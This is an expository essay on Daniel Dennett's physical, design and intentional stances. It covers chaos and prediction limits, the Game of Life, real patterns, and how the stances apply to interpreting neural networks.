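# Dennett's physical stance: predicting a system from its physics alone

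## The three stances, and when prediction from physics is feasible

The physical stance is the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's (1942–2024) term for predicting what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. He compared it with two strategies that take less work. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a system and its parts will do what they are designed to do. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what such an agent ought to do. The same person can apply all three methods to the same machine.

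Philosophers have mostly used the three stances to argue about what beliefs are. AI researchers have since borrowed the vocabulary to argue about what one learns by examining the inside of a neural network and whether it helps to say that the network wants something. The physical stance underlies both debates because people turn to the other two stances largely when predicting from physics would take too much work.

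### The repairman, the redesigner and the opponent

Dennett introduced the three stances in *Intentional Systems* (1971; reprinted in *Brainstorms*, 1978), using the example of a chess-playing computer. Suppose you want to know the computer's next move.

If you have a chess computer's program, you can predict its move by following the instructions by hand. This is the design stance, and it relies on the notion of function. A radio engineer's wiring diagram has a symbol for each resistor and transistor, and the engineer predicts how the circuit will behave by assuming that each part does its job. The parts can be any size. For the chess computer, they might be strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or single transistors and switches. Much everyday prediction works this way too, as when you expect a typewriter bell to ring near the margin or a match to light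 when you strike it.

You could also predict the computer's output from the physical stance, ignoring the program and tracing the energy from your keystroke through every component until type hits the paper. Dennett called this "pointless and herculean" but held that it would work in principle. He thought quantum randomness would not prevent it, because in a digital machine such disturbances cancel out instead of adding up, unless someone has wired in a radium randomizer to amplify them.

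By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design. An opponent can instead work out the best move, given the aims of chess, the rules, and the information the machine has, and predict that the machine will play it. This is the intentional stance. Like the design stance, it assumes that the machine works as designed, but it also assumes that the design is good. An opponent therefore won't foresee a bug that makes the program give away its queen, though a programmer reading the code might. The prediction can also fail because the position has no single best move, or because the opponent misjudges what information the machine has or plays worse chess than the machine, as every human now does against a good engine.

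Dennett has an opponent take the intentional stance, a redesigner the design stance, and a repairman the physical stance. The choice is pragmatic, and a person can switch stances without contradicting himself. Dennett calls a thing an intentional system when the intentional stance yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. This standard is low enough that in later work he counts thermostats and clams as intentional systems.

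The intentional stance requires few assumptions about a system's internal workings. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, discusses Dennett's example of two robot copies of a woman named Mary. One robot runs processes that closely model Mary's own, while the other produces the same outputs by a quite different computation. Mary's beliefs and desires predict the actions of all three equally well, so attributing them to a system doesn't show which computation it is running.

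Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) point out in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* that Dennett uses the term "design stance" in two senses. Sometimes it means only assuming that a thing has parts with functions. At other times it also means reconstructing the reasons of a designer, even if that designer is "Mother Nature", and so includes taking the intentional stance toward the designer. Vermaas and colleagues propose splitting the design stance in two. The physical stance is unaffected, because it assumes nothing about functions or designers.

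### Why malfunction belongs to physics

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), reprinted in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), uses a simpler machine, an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by glancing at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight, or whether its parts are brass or silicon. But predicting what the clock will do when somebody pumps it full of liquid helium requires knowing what it is made of and what extreme cold does to that material.

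Dennett claims that, in general, only the physical stance can predict malfunction. A design-stance prediction assumes that nothing is broken, so it cannot predict a breakdown. The intentional stance inherits this assumption. A prediction from physics starts from the object's actual state, including any defect such as a cracked gear. Dennett allows one exception, for products that manufacturers design to fail after a certain time, because that failure is part of their function.

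Physics can predict that a gear will stick at 3 a.m., but calling the stuck gear a malfunction requires knowing what the gear was for, and that knowledge comes from the design stance. Baker (2009) observes in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* that the laws of physics apply equally to machines that work and machines that do not. When the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, particles changed their arrangement, but this was a malfunction only because people had built the shuttle to come down whole.

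Baker also defines malfunction narrowly, as failure when a competent operator uses the thing under the conditions it was designed for. By that definition, the clock in liquid helium does not malfunction, and neither does a car with an empty tank. Yet the design stance still fails to predict what the clock will do. Dennett's point is therefore better put more broadly, by saying that predictions from design fail whenever the conditions the designer assumed no longer hold, whether or not the result counts as a malfunction.

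People can also predict breakdowns without using any of the three stances. If a repair shop's records show that one clock in fifty fails each year, the shop can use that rate to forecast failures without any physics, though it cannot predict which clock will fail, or how.

### What a prediction from physics needs

In *True Believers*, Dennett calls it a "dogma of the physical sciences" that the physical strategy will always work in principle. The full version of the strategy comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician who imagined predicting the entire future of the universe from its present state. The usable versions are local and modest.

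Predicting a system from its physics requires knowing its state precisely enough and knowing the laws that matter for it. It also requires enough computation to get from the state to the outcome before the outcome happens. Because the answer comes out in physical terms, one must also be able to translate it into the terms of the original question.

Dennett's easy examples meet all four demands easily. Predicting that "when the snows come that branch will break" takes a rough idea of how thick the branch is and how heavy snow can get, but not the position of each snowflake. A cook who predicts what happens to a pot left too long on the burner needs to know the heat, the time and the contents. In both cases a few quantities are enough, the calculation is short enough to do by feel, and the result is already in the terms of the question (the branch breaks, the stew burns).

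Predicting a chess computer's moves from physics is impractical because, as Dennett put it in 1971, the number of variables that matter would overwhelm the most prodigious calculator. Some predictions from physics are easy, though, such as "Nothing will happen, because it isn't plugged in" and "it won't work with all that flood water in it". In these cases, a single physical fact settles the outcome, whatever the other variables are. That is why a repairman can use the physical stance when the computer's opponent cannot. Whether the stance is feasible depends little on how large the object is or how well it is understood.

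### When small errors grow

Sometimes the obstacle lies in knowing the state. In a chaotic system, two starting states that differ by a tiny amount δ₀ drift apart exponentially, so that after a time *t* the gap is about

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is a positive number that measures how fast the gap grows. Read δ₀ as the error in one's measurement. If the prediction is useful until the error reaches some tolerable size Δ, then it is useful for a time

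T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Now measure a thousand times more precisely. The error δ₀ shrinks to δ₀/1000, and T grows by ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. Another thousandfold improvement buys another 6.9/λ and no more. If errors double every two days, for instance, λ is about 0.35 per day, and instruments a thousand times better extend the forecast by 20 days. The effort multiplies while the reward only adds up. (The formula holds while the gap is still small; later the gap levels off at roughly the size of the system's whole range.)

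Even the orbits of the planets, the leading example for Laplace's programme, are chaotic. No model of them stays valid for more than a few tens of millions of years, around one per cent of the Solar System's age.

For weather, the traditional view is more pessimistic than the formula. With a single λ, reducing the error in the starting state always extends the horizon, however slightly. But the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small-scale errors grow so fast that useful forecasts stop at about two weeks. That limit now looks less firm. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports skilful hindcasts, meaning forecasts of weather that has already happened, out to at least 33 days. The researchers used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to adjust the starting state until the run matched the record. This shows that a good enough starting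 state exists, but the method finds it using data on the later weather, which a forecaster does not have. The same starting states also improved forecasts from a second model, Pangu-Weather, but by less, so part of the gain probably came from cancelling GraphCast's own biases.

Unlike with the weather, small errors in our knowledge of a working digital computer's state die away, because its circuits pull a slightly wrong voltage back to the nearest proper level. Predicting the computer from its physics is still impractical because it takes too much calculation.

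### A world where the physics is free

A world whose state and laws are known perfectly would let us study the difficulty of calculation on its own. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) finds one in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. Life runs on a grid of square cells, each of them on or off. At each tick of time, one rule sets every cell's next state according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, the cell is on next, whatever it was before. With any other count, the cell is off next.

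In this example, three cells in a horizontal row are on and all the others are off. The neighbour counts for the row and its surroundings are below. The cells that are on are the middle three of the middle line.

```
1 2 3 2 1
1 1 2 1 1
1 2 3 2 1
```

The centre cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. The cells at either end of the row have one each, so they go off. The cells directly above and below the centre have three each, so they come on. The four cells diagonal to the centre have two each, so they stay off. This leaves a vertical column of three. In the second generation, the same counts apply with the grid turned on its side, so the top and bottom cells of the column go off, the cells to the left and right of the centre come on, and the horizontal row returns. Dennett calls this pattern a flasher, and it repeats forever unless something runs into it.

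In this world, prediction from the physical stance is perfect because there is no measurement error, nothing is hidden, and the whole of physics is a rule that a child can apply. Cells also form larger objects. A glider is a five-cell shape that reappears one square further along the diagonal every four generations. An eater is a shape that destroys a glider in four generations and then repairs itself. Someone who reasons about gliders and eaters is taking a simple version of the design stance. They can predict a good deal without updating any cells, with a small risk of error because stray debris can wreck either shape.

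One can in principle build a universal Turing machine, a computer able to run any program, out of such parts. Dennett cites the science writer William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing pattern containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells. At one millimetre per cell, the screen to show it would be three kilometres across. The computer could run a chess program that plays against itself, and we could then try to predict White's next move.

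One way to answer is to update every cell. Dennett estimates that this would involve a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand generations. Assuming 10¹³ cells and 300,000 generations, that is 3 × 10¹⁸ updates, each of which requires checking eight neighbours. A machine that did a trillion updates a second would take about five weeks. The other way is to look at the chess position and work out White's best move, which takes a decent player a minute or two.

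The comparison is a little unfair to the physicist, whose five weeks of updating yield the exact state of every cell, with no possibility of error. The chess player gets only a guess, which fails if the program plays badly or if debris drifts in and breaks the computer during the game. In a footnote Dennett concedes that the intentional stance usually eliminates only about ninety per cent of the legal moves, which would leave three in a position with thirty.

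The physicist's prediction is a list of ten trillion ons and offs, which still has to be translated into a chess move. This takes what Dennett calls an interpretation scheme, which specifies that a particular stream of gliders counts as "rook takes queen". Conway's rule does not contain the scheme, so somebody has to find it, and a person who had no idea that the pattern was a computer would probably see only dots.

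### Questions that no amount of updating settles

Anyone with enough time can compute generation one million of any finite Life pattern exactly, but even perfect knowledge of Life's physics does not answer every question about it. *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata* (2009) states that it is undecidable whether a given pattern eventually fades, leaving every cell off, or has some living cells at every future time. This means that no single procedure gives the right answer for all patterns.

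The reason is that Life can run any program, using the computer made of gliders. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A Life pattern can be arranged to wipe itself out if the program it runs stops, so a procedure that could tell which patterns fade could also tell which programs stop. No such procedure can therefore exist. If a pattern does fade, running it for long enough will show this, but if it never fades, you may run it forever without finding that out. Wolfram Science, the website for Stephen Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*, gives examples from a system related to Life. One starting pattern dies after 36 steps and another after 1,017, while the fate of two more is still unclear after a million.

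The word "general" matters here, because many particular patterns, such as the flasher, have an obvious fate. Infinite room matters too. A bounded region has only finitely many arrangements, so a pattern in it must either die or repeat, and running it long enough shows which. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the mathematics of games, classifies the bounded question as PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory.

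Undecidability concerns a system's endless future. A separate problem is how much computation it takes to predict the system's state at one particular moment. The flasher is a row at every even-numbered generation, so we can know its state at generation one million without simulating it. Some systems seem to have no such shortcut, and the only way to learn step *n* is to go through all the steps before it. Wolfram named this computational irreducibility in the 1980s.

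The definition of irreducibility has to allow for programs that take slightly different steps, since such a program can always be written. In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn's (2023) definition is roughly that a function is irreducible if every program that computes its *n*th value must pass, in order, through results close to the first value, the second, and so on. "Close" means that a short further calculation, taking about one *n*th of the total running time, turns each result into the true value. Using a similar definition, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) proved in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that no computation of the *n*th state can be faster than the simulation itself.

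Zwirn lists candidates that may satisfy the definition, but wrote in 2023 that a proof for any of them was out of reach. One candidate, drawn from Life, involves numbering all the starting patterns and counting how many of the first *n* are still alive after *n* generations. So irreducibility was at that point a well-supported suspicion about systems like Life. *More Really is Different* (2008) makes a weaker but better-supported claim that direct simulation is the only viable general method of predicting systems that can act as universal computers. Faster methods can still work in special cases, and Life programmers use them. The Hashlife algorithm stores the futures of blocks that keep recurring, and can skip enormous numbers of generations when a pattern is regular enough.

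Even if the chess-playing pattern is irreducible, the opponent can guess White's move just as well, because the guess doesn't require the state of every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld demonstrated the point on simple one-dimensional relatives of Life. They grouped cells into blocks, discarded most of the detail, and looked for a rule that governed the blocks directly. Some systems that are irreducible cell by cell became predictable at this coarser level, and sometimes quick to compute. Irreducibility therefore rules out a shortcut to the complete state, but not to a rougher prediction, provided that somebody has found a way of grouping the cells that works.

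## Whether a perfect physical predictor would miss anything

People settle for rougher predictions because they cannot calculate everything. The American philosopher Robert Nozick suggested to Dennett the example of Martians who could, beings so intelligent that we are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They track every particle on Wall Street and predict, days in advance, the exact ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average. They never think of a broker as wanting or believing anything, because they don't need to.

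This is a problem for Dennett because he holds that having beliefs is nothing more than being an intentional system. Many people would say that a thermostat does not really believe the room is cold, since an engineer can explain everything it does without mentioning beliefs. But the Martians can explain everything we do in the same way, so by that reasoning we have no beliefs either. Otherwise, we have beliefs relative to one another but not relative to the Martians, and whether you believe there is milk in the fridge depends on how clever the observer is.

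### The share order and the spark plug

In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, having predicted every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have dialled with another finger or worded the order differently, or a colleague could have placed it, without changing what the market did next. Dennett argues that Martians who do not see this have missed a real pattern. Similarly, a person does not understand a petrol engine without realising that many different devices could fit the spark plug's socket and run the engine equally well.

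The Martians might not miss this. The laws they use also cover cases that never happen, so they could recalculate the afternoon with a different finger on the dial and find the market unchanged. After enough recalculations, they would have a vast list of movements that all have the effect of ordering 500 shares. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) conceded that some unimaginably long but finite list of physical conditions would match every prediction from the intentional stance. He added that the same is true of "is a herbivore", and that herbivores are still perfectly real. After this concession, the dispute shifts from prediction to whether someone who has the whole list, but no short rule for why its entries belong together, lacks anything.

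### The dinner guest

Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They watch Mrs Gardner answer a call from her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss. She asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will brake at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian because the Earthling made no such calculations.

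Dennett admits a serious flaw in this story. A Martian who bets with an Earthling already treats the Earthling as having beliefs and a desire to win, so it is hard to see how he could overlook the same pattern in the Gardners. To fix this, Dennett suggests disguising the Earthling as a Martian, but he cares more about what the flaw shows. One can take the physical stance toward any intelligent being, even oneself, but anyone who observes, theorises and predicts must also see himself as doing those things. The Martians must therefore have the concept of belief, but it does not follow that they are wrong to leave it out of their account of us.

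A listener in Oxford objected that the Martian could include the Earthling in his calculations and so predict what the Earthling would say. Dennett replied that the Martian would then see the words appear one by one, as if on a Ouija board, but would still not know how a creature with so little information had produced a true sentence.

But the contest proves less than Dennett wants. Anyone can predict that a marble dropped into a bowl will end up at the bottom, without tracing its bounces. A Martian who could only trace paths step by step would find that prediction just as magical, though it has nothing to do with beliefs. Dennett needs a case in which the regularity the Martian misses involves what something means.

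### Two black boxes

In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) describes two boxes connected by a wire, a story he later called an improvement on his Martian example. Pressing button *a* on box A makes a red light flash on box B, and pressing button *b* makes a green one flash. Each press sends a string of 10,000 bits down the wire, and the same string is almost never sent twice. Scientists open the boxes, find an ordinary computer in each, and can trace every step by which a given string leads to its light. If they change even one bit of a string, an amber light nearly always comes on. But they cannot tell which light a new string will cause without working through everything box B would do with it.

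The two builders then arrive and explain the boxes. Each had filled a computer with facts about the world and rules for deducing more. Button *a* makes box A send an English sentence that its database counts as true, and button *b* makes it send one that its database counts as false. Box B checks the sentence against its own database and flashes red for true, green for false and amber for anything that is not a well-formed sentence. With this explanation, anyone can compose a string that produces a red flash, for instance by encoding "Whales don't fly". The scientists could not do this before, even though they had the complete causal history of every flash.

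A design-stance description predicts the lights well without mentioning truth or belief: a string turns the light red if, once decoded, it matches or follows from something in box B's database. A critic might therefore say that the scientists merely forgot the design stance. But that description does not explain why box A, which a different person built with a different program, keeps sending sentences that box B accepts. The boxes agree because both builders stocked their databases mostly with truths about the same world, though some of what they took for facts has since turned out false. Unlike anything about the marble in the bowl, that explanation depends on what the strings mean.

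### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) put themselves in a position similar to that of the fable's imaginary scientists. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles with a design that engineers understand completely. Another team had already photographed the chip and mapped the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it running video games. Jonas and Kording studied the simulation with methods that neuroscientists use on brains, and treated three games as the chip's behaviours.

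Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from the chip. In 1,565 cases this made no difference, in 1,560 it stopped all three games, and some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs does some simple job, such as part of an addition, that the other games happened not to need, so it would be misleading to call it a Donkey Kong transistor. They also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, although they knew that these had no direct part in setting it. Another method reduced the activity of the whole chip to six components, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. None of the methods revealed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and has an arithmetic unit carry it out on numbers held in registers,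 which is what engineering students learn.

The simulation predicted every transistor's state without revealing the chip's design, but the study does not show that the design is impossible to find in such data. Jonas and Kording call their use of the methods naive. The chip only started up its games, with no one playing them, and the researchers think tasks that isolated a single operation would have made the transistor removals more informative. The features they failed to find were registers and adders, so the result bears on the design stance and only indirectly on beliefs.

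### Why a lectern does not count

If the Martians miss a pattern, Dennett has to say when attributing beliefs picks out a pattern at all. He raised this problem using the lectern in front of him as an example. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, and so correctly predict that it will stay put. If a correct prediction is enough, then everything is an intentional system.

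In *True Believers*, Dennett answers that we already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs to fit, so the intentional stance gave us no new power to predict. Taken alone, this answer helps Nozick, since the Martians also already know what we will do. *Get Real* gives a better answer, that a single successful prediction counts for very little. With people, animals and chess computers, a few beliefs and desires plus the assumption of rationality yield any number of predictions about new situations, and most of them come true. The lectern's beliefs and desires yield only one prediction, which "it stays where it is" states more briefly. How much a set of beliefs and desires predicts does not depend on whether the observer needs it to make predictions.

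### Counting the bits

*Real Patterns* gives "more briefly" a precise meaning. Dennett printed six frames, A to F, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made every frame. It printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, to form five black bars, and it added random errors. Frame D is almost perfect, a quarter of the dots in A and C are wrong, and nobody can see the bars in F.

Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett calls this description the bit map, and counts a pattern as real if some exact description of the data is shorter. For frame D, one can send the rule for the bars and a list of the exceptions. Identifying one dot among 900 takes log₂ 900 ≈ 9.8 bits, so a list of about 90 exceptions is as long as the bit map. Frame A has about 225 exceptions, and listing them would take about 2,250 bits, two and a half times the length of the bit map.

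A better code does find the bars in frame A. If a fraction *p* of the dots are wrong, an ideal code spends log₂(1/(1−*p*)) bits on each dot that fits the bars and log₂(1/*p*) on each dot that does not. On average this comes to

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

bits per dot. (A code can average less than one bit per dot by encoding many dots together.) With *p* = 0.25, the 675 correct dots cost about 0.415 bits each and the 225 wrong ones 2 bits each, or about 730 bits in all. The small fixed cost of describing the bars comes on top.

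| Wrong dots | Cost of listing each exception | Cost with an ideal code |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| 90 (10%) | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| 225 (25%) | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
| 450 (50%) | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

So frame A fails the test under one coding scheme and passes under another. The bars count as a pattern under Dennett's definition, which requires only that a shorter description exist, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". But the patterns people notice do depend on the format. Hardly anyone would suspect that frame B contained bars if it were written in hexadecimal digits. The choice of code is also limited. A frame can be sent as the single letter "F" only if sender and receiver have already agreed what "F" means, and a system with a name for every possible frame would need names 900 bits long.

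Under the definition, frame F may contain a real pattern, though not one that anybody could see in the dots. The errors came from a pseudo-random number generator, which is a short program. Someone who knew the generator and its starting value might be able to reproduce the frame exactly in fewer than 900 bits.

### Two bettors, both rich

A pattern only has to describe the data more efficiently than the bit map does, not more efficiently than every other pattern does, so one set of data can contain several. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones bets on the bars and allows for many errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones calls noise, and is wrong only five per cent of the time. Brown tells Jones that the bars are a mere appearance. Jones replies that Brown's pattern takes much longer to calculate, and that his quick bets are making him just as rich as Brown.

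Dennett thinks two observers could attribute different beliefs to a woman named Ella, make different predictions about some of her most important decisions, and still be right equally often over the years. A physicist who worked in enough detail could say beforehand which observer would be right each time. In Dennett's view, this would not show which observer had found her real beliefs. Both observers expect some failures and put them down to noise, and there may be no further fact about which beliefs are hers.

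### Too many patterns?

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that Dennett has no way to rule out any pattern as unreal. Any data can be described as the sum of any pattern and a remainder. Frame A, for example, is a checkerboard with about half the dots wrong. The checkerboard fails the compression test because describing the frame as a checkerboard plus errors saves no bits, but McAllister objects that the saving depends on the noise as well as the pattern. A cause can keep producing the same pattern while everything else that affects the data changes. With the right new noise, a bogus pattern will then give a shorter description than the pattern the cause produces.

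McAllister makes a similar objection to using successful prediction as the test. A pattern that predicts badly is still there in the new data, with more noise, and any limit on the noise would be arbitrary. The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter test in 2007, but on McAllister's reading, it allows at most one real pattern in each set of data. Measurements of sea level contain several, including a bulge at the equator from the Earth's rotation and broad hills and valleys from uneven gravity. McAllister concludes that all patterns are real, since something in the world causes every part of the data. For example, astronomers once dismissed the marks that ozone leaves in starlight as noise, but a later researcher used them to trace the history of ozone in the atmosphere.

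The argument about rearranged noise is weaker than it looks, because Dennett calls a pattern real *in some data* and can accept that enough noise removes it from other data. But McAllister's conclusion would greatly weaken the charge against the Martians. They would overlook something real by ignoring beliefs, but so would anyone who ignored the checkerboard. Dennett would then have to rely on what the pattern explains, such as the agreement between the two boxes, rather than on its mere existence.

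The philosopher Tyler Millhouse defends a firmer realism in *Really Real Patterns* (2021). As the Santa Fe Institute summarises it, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. Millhouse measures that complexity by the length of the program that would translate a system's physical states into the pattern's terms. You could read a game of chess into the molecules of a stone by pairing each of their states with a move, but the program would need a separate entry for every move. A chess computer needs only one short rule for all the moves. This measure does more than Dennett's test to rule out fanciful readings, but it takes the physical description as its starting point.

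### Is physics privileged?

Maraguat (2010), in *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, questions that starting point. He thinks Dennett was right to insist on the share order, but that this only half answers Nozick. A physicalist can agree that patterns of belief are objective and still say they are patterns in the behaviour of things without beliefs, and that only those things are fully real. To rule this out, Dennett would have to show that physical patterns are no more objective than patterns of belief. Maraguat finds an argument for this in Dennett's own reply. Someone who followed every atom in an oxidation reaction, but did not see how much the atoms' movements could vary without affecting the result, would miss the oxidation just as the Martians miss the share order.

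Dennett never quite says this. In *Real Patterns*, he writes of a neurophysiological "bit map" underneath our descriptions of people, and he adds in a footnote that predictions from the physical stance "trump" those from the other stances, though they usually require an impractical amount of computation.

The Game of Life may encourage the idea that physics has a bottom level that fixes everything else, since the game's cells are such a level. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, warns that current physics has no such level. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity do not form a single theory, and the sciences do not stack up in one order from small to large. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, applies the idea of real patterns within physics, which describes matter as particles at one scale and as continuous at another, though he thinks the idea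 only partly explains how such descriptions fit together.

Ladyman still gives physics a special place because it covers the widest range of scales and because attempts to explain life or thought by adding new physical ingredients just for them have failed. Physical descriptions also often remain usable where others no longer apply. For example, when the simple laws of pressure and volume stop holding for a gas, the theory of its moving particles still describes it.

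This gives physics a wider scope, but it does not make physical patterns more real than the rest. The complete physical state of the broker and his surroundings determines whether he has ordered 500 shares, but the order leaves the position of almost every particle undetermined. A Martian with a way to translate could therefore work out the order from the particles, but nobody could do the reverse.

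## Whether studying a neural network's insides is taking the physical stance

AI researchers can read every number inside a neural network and repeat any of its calculations, yet they often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. They are in nearly the same position as a Martian who has the particles but cannot translate them into an explanation. A neural network is, in effect, a very large formula that turns inputs into outputs. Its weights are numbers set during training, and its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for a given input. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's outputs by finding the internal processes that cause them. Researchers disagree about which of Dennett's stances this work belongs to, and the answer affects which failures one can expect it to catch.

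### A network with four weights

This network is small enough to follow completely:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

The function relu replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The network has two units. One multiplies the input by a weight of 1 and the other by a weight of −1, and each then applies relu. The network multiplies each result by an output weight of 1 and adds the two to get the output.

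Suppose the input is −3. An engineer could describe the physical process in the chip, which holds −3 as a row of 32 high and low voltages. Charge moves through the transistors until they produce another row that differs only in the sign bit. Someone with the weights could instead calculate that the activations are 0 and 3, which add up to 3. Someone who knew only that the network computes absolute values would answer 3 at once.

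Suppose a fault changes one bit of the second output weight. In the usual 32-bit format, the chip stores 1.0 with an exponent field of 01111111, or 127. The format subtracts 127 from this field to get the exponent, so the weight is 2⁰ = 1. If the field's lowest bit flips from 1 to 0, the field becomes 126 and the weight becomes 2⁻¹ = 0.5. For an input of −3, the output falls from 3 to 1.5. For an input of 3, the output stays at 3, so someone who tests only positive numbers won't notice the fault.

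Someone who knows what the network is for still predicts 3, as does someone who does the arithmetic with the weights in the saved file. Only someone who starts from the actual state of the chip predicts 1.5. Predicting that a failing memory cell or a stray particle would flip the bit takes physics, as Dennett held for malfunctions in general, although anyone could read the damaged memory afterwards and redo the sum with 0.5.

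Training can also go wrong while the chip works perfectly. If training had stopped with the second output weight at 0.9, the network would output 2.7 for −3, and the saved weights would show this.

| Situation, with an input of −3 | Prediction from "it computes absolute values" | Prediction from the saved weights | Prediction from the chip's physical state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 3 | 3 | 3 |
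| Training stopped at 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| One bit flips after saving | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

### Where the arithmetic belongs

The dispute is about the middle column. The essay *Making the “stance” explicit* assigns it to what it calls the physical or structural stance, which explains behaviour by how a system's parts interact. Its example is explaining a network's output by which combinations of neurons fired.

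Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a different scheme, the three levels that neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps and representations it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical machinery that carries out the steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put multiplication by the weights at the implementation level, together with the hardware. In their view, researchers already know essentially everything about this level, and the task of interpretability is to find the algorithm at the level above.

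One can also draw the line lower, so that the algorithmic level covers everything about how a network computes its output, including its weights and its circuits (groups of connected units that do one job), and only the hardware lies below. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, leaves the hardware out because electronic, mechanical or magnetic parts could all carry out the same computation if organised in the right way. Rabiza therefore treats an account of a network's functional parts as a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately omits physical details and is still good enough for most work on explaining AI.

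A person who multiplies a neural network's activations by its weights is taking the design stance at a very detailed level, not the physical stance as Dennett defines it. They use no law of nature, and they rely on the computer's multipliers to work as designed, just as one does when predicting Dennett's chess computer from the design stance.

Still, the word "structural" refers to something real, because a person doing the arithmetic needn't assume that the network is good at anything or know what it is for. In this respect the weights resemble the rule of the Game of Life, which is the physics of the Life world but a program in ours. Predicting from the weights takes the same four things as predicting from physics, and researchers usually have three of them: the exact state, the exact rules and enough computing power. They lack the fourth, a translation into the terms people would use to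 ask a question.

A translation of the tiny network has to get its intermediate steps right as well as its outputs. Squaring −3 and taking the square root also gives 3, so "it squares the input and takes the root" predicts every output correctly. But that description is wrong about how this network works, because the number 9 never appears among the activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations, layer by layer. This test is stricter than Dennett's for the intentional stance, which doesn't depend on how a system arrives at its behaviour.

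### Whether a trained network has a design

If interpretability takes the design stance, whose design does it study? A person chose the four weights above, but an automatic procedure sets the weights of a large language model, adjusting them little by little to reduce errors on the training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that such networks are grown rather than built, because no human wrote a blueprint for how they should do their tasks.

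Vermaas and colleagues distinguish two design stances, which give different answers here. One, the intentional designer stance, involves reconstructing a designer's reasons. This works for what engineers chose, such as the layout of the layers and the quantity that training should reduce, but it doesn't help with a unit in the fifth layer that nobody planned.

In the teleological design stance, the person making the prediction assigns the functions. When investigators find that a spark from a light switch set off a gas explosion, they can say the switch functioned as a detonator, though no one designed it for that. By this standard, a trained network can have as much of a design as its investigators find in it.

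As Rabiza recounts, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied units that respond to curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They traced the connections back to the input and found that simple edge filters feed into units for lines and early curves, which feed into the curve detectors. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this plan. The handmade curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones, which is strong evidence that the plan was right for that part of the network.

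The parts are not always so easy to pick out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) warns that a network's obvious components, such as single neurons, often have no distinct function of their own. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, whose work Rabiza also describes, split the activity of a 512-neuron layer in a small language model into more than 4,000 patterns, called features. Many of these had a recognisable subject, such as legal language or DNA sequences, and people found them much easier to interpret than the neurons.

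Where a function came from still matters, because a history of selection for a trait gives some reason to expect the trait to last. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whom Vermaas and colleagues discuss, imagines an organism that has acquired perfectly rational dispositions by pure accident. Anyone who knew this would be foolish to expect the rational behaviour to continue. Training gives a neural network a history of selection, so one can expect a curve detector to keep detecting curves in pictures like those it was trained on. That history gives much less reason to expect it to do so in unfamiliar pictures.

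Calling GPT "just a text predictor" accurately describes what OpenAI trained it to do. But as *Making the “stance” explicit* points out, the word "just" adds the claim that no other kind of explanation is worth looking for, and the training objective doesn't establish that.

### When the hardware changes the answer

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe neural networks as deterministic functions on which experiments are perfectly reproducible. This is true of the mathematics, but the services through which most people use language models can give different outputs for the same input.

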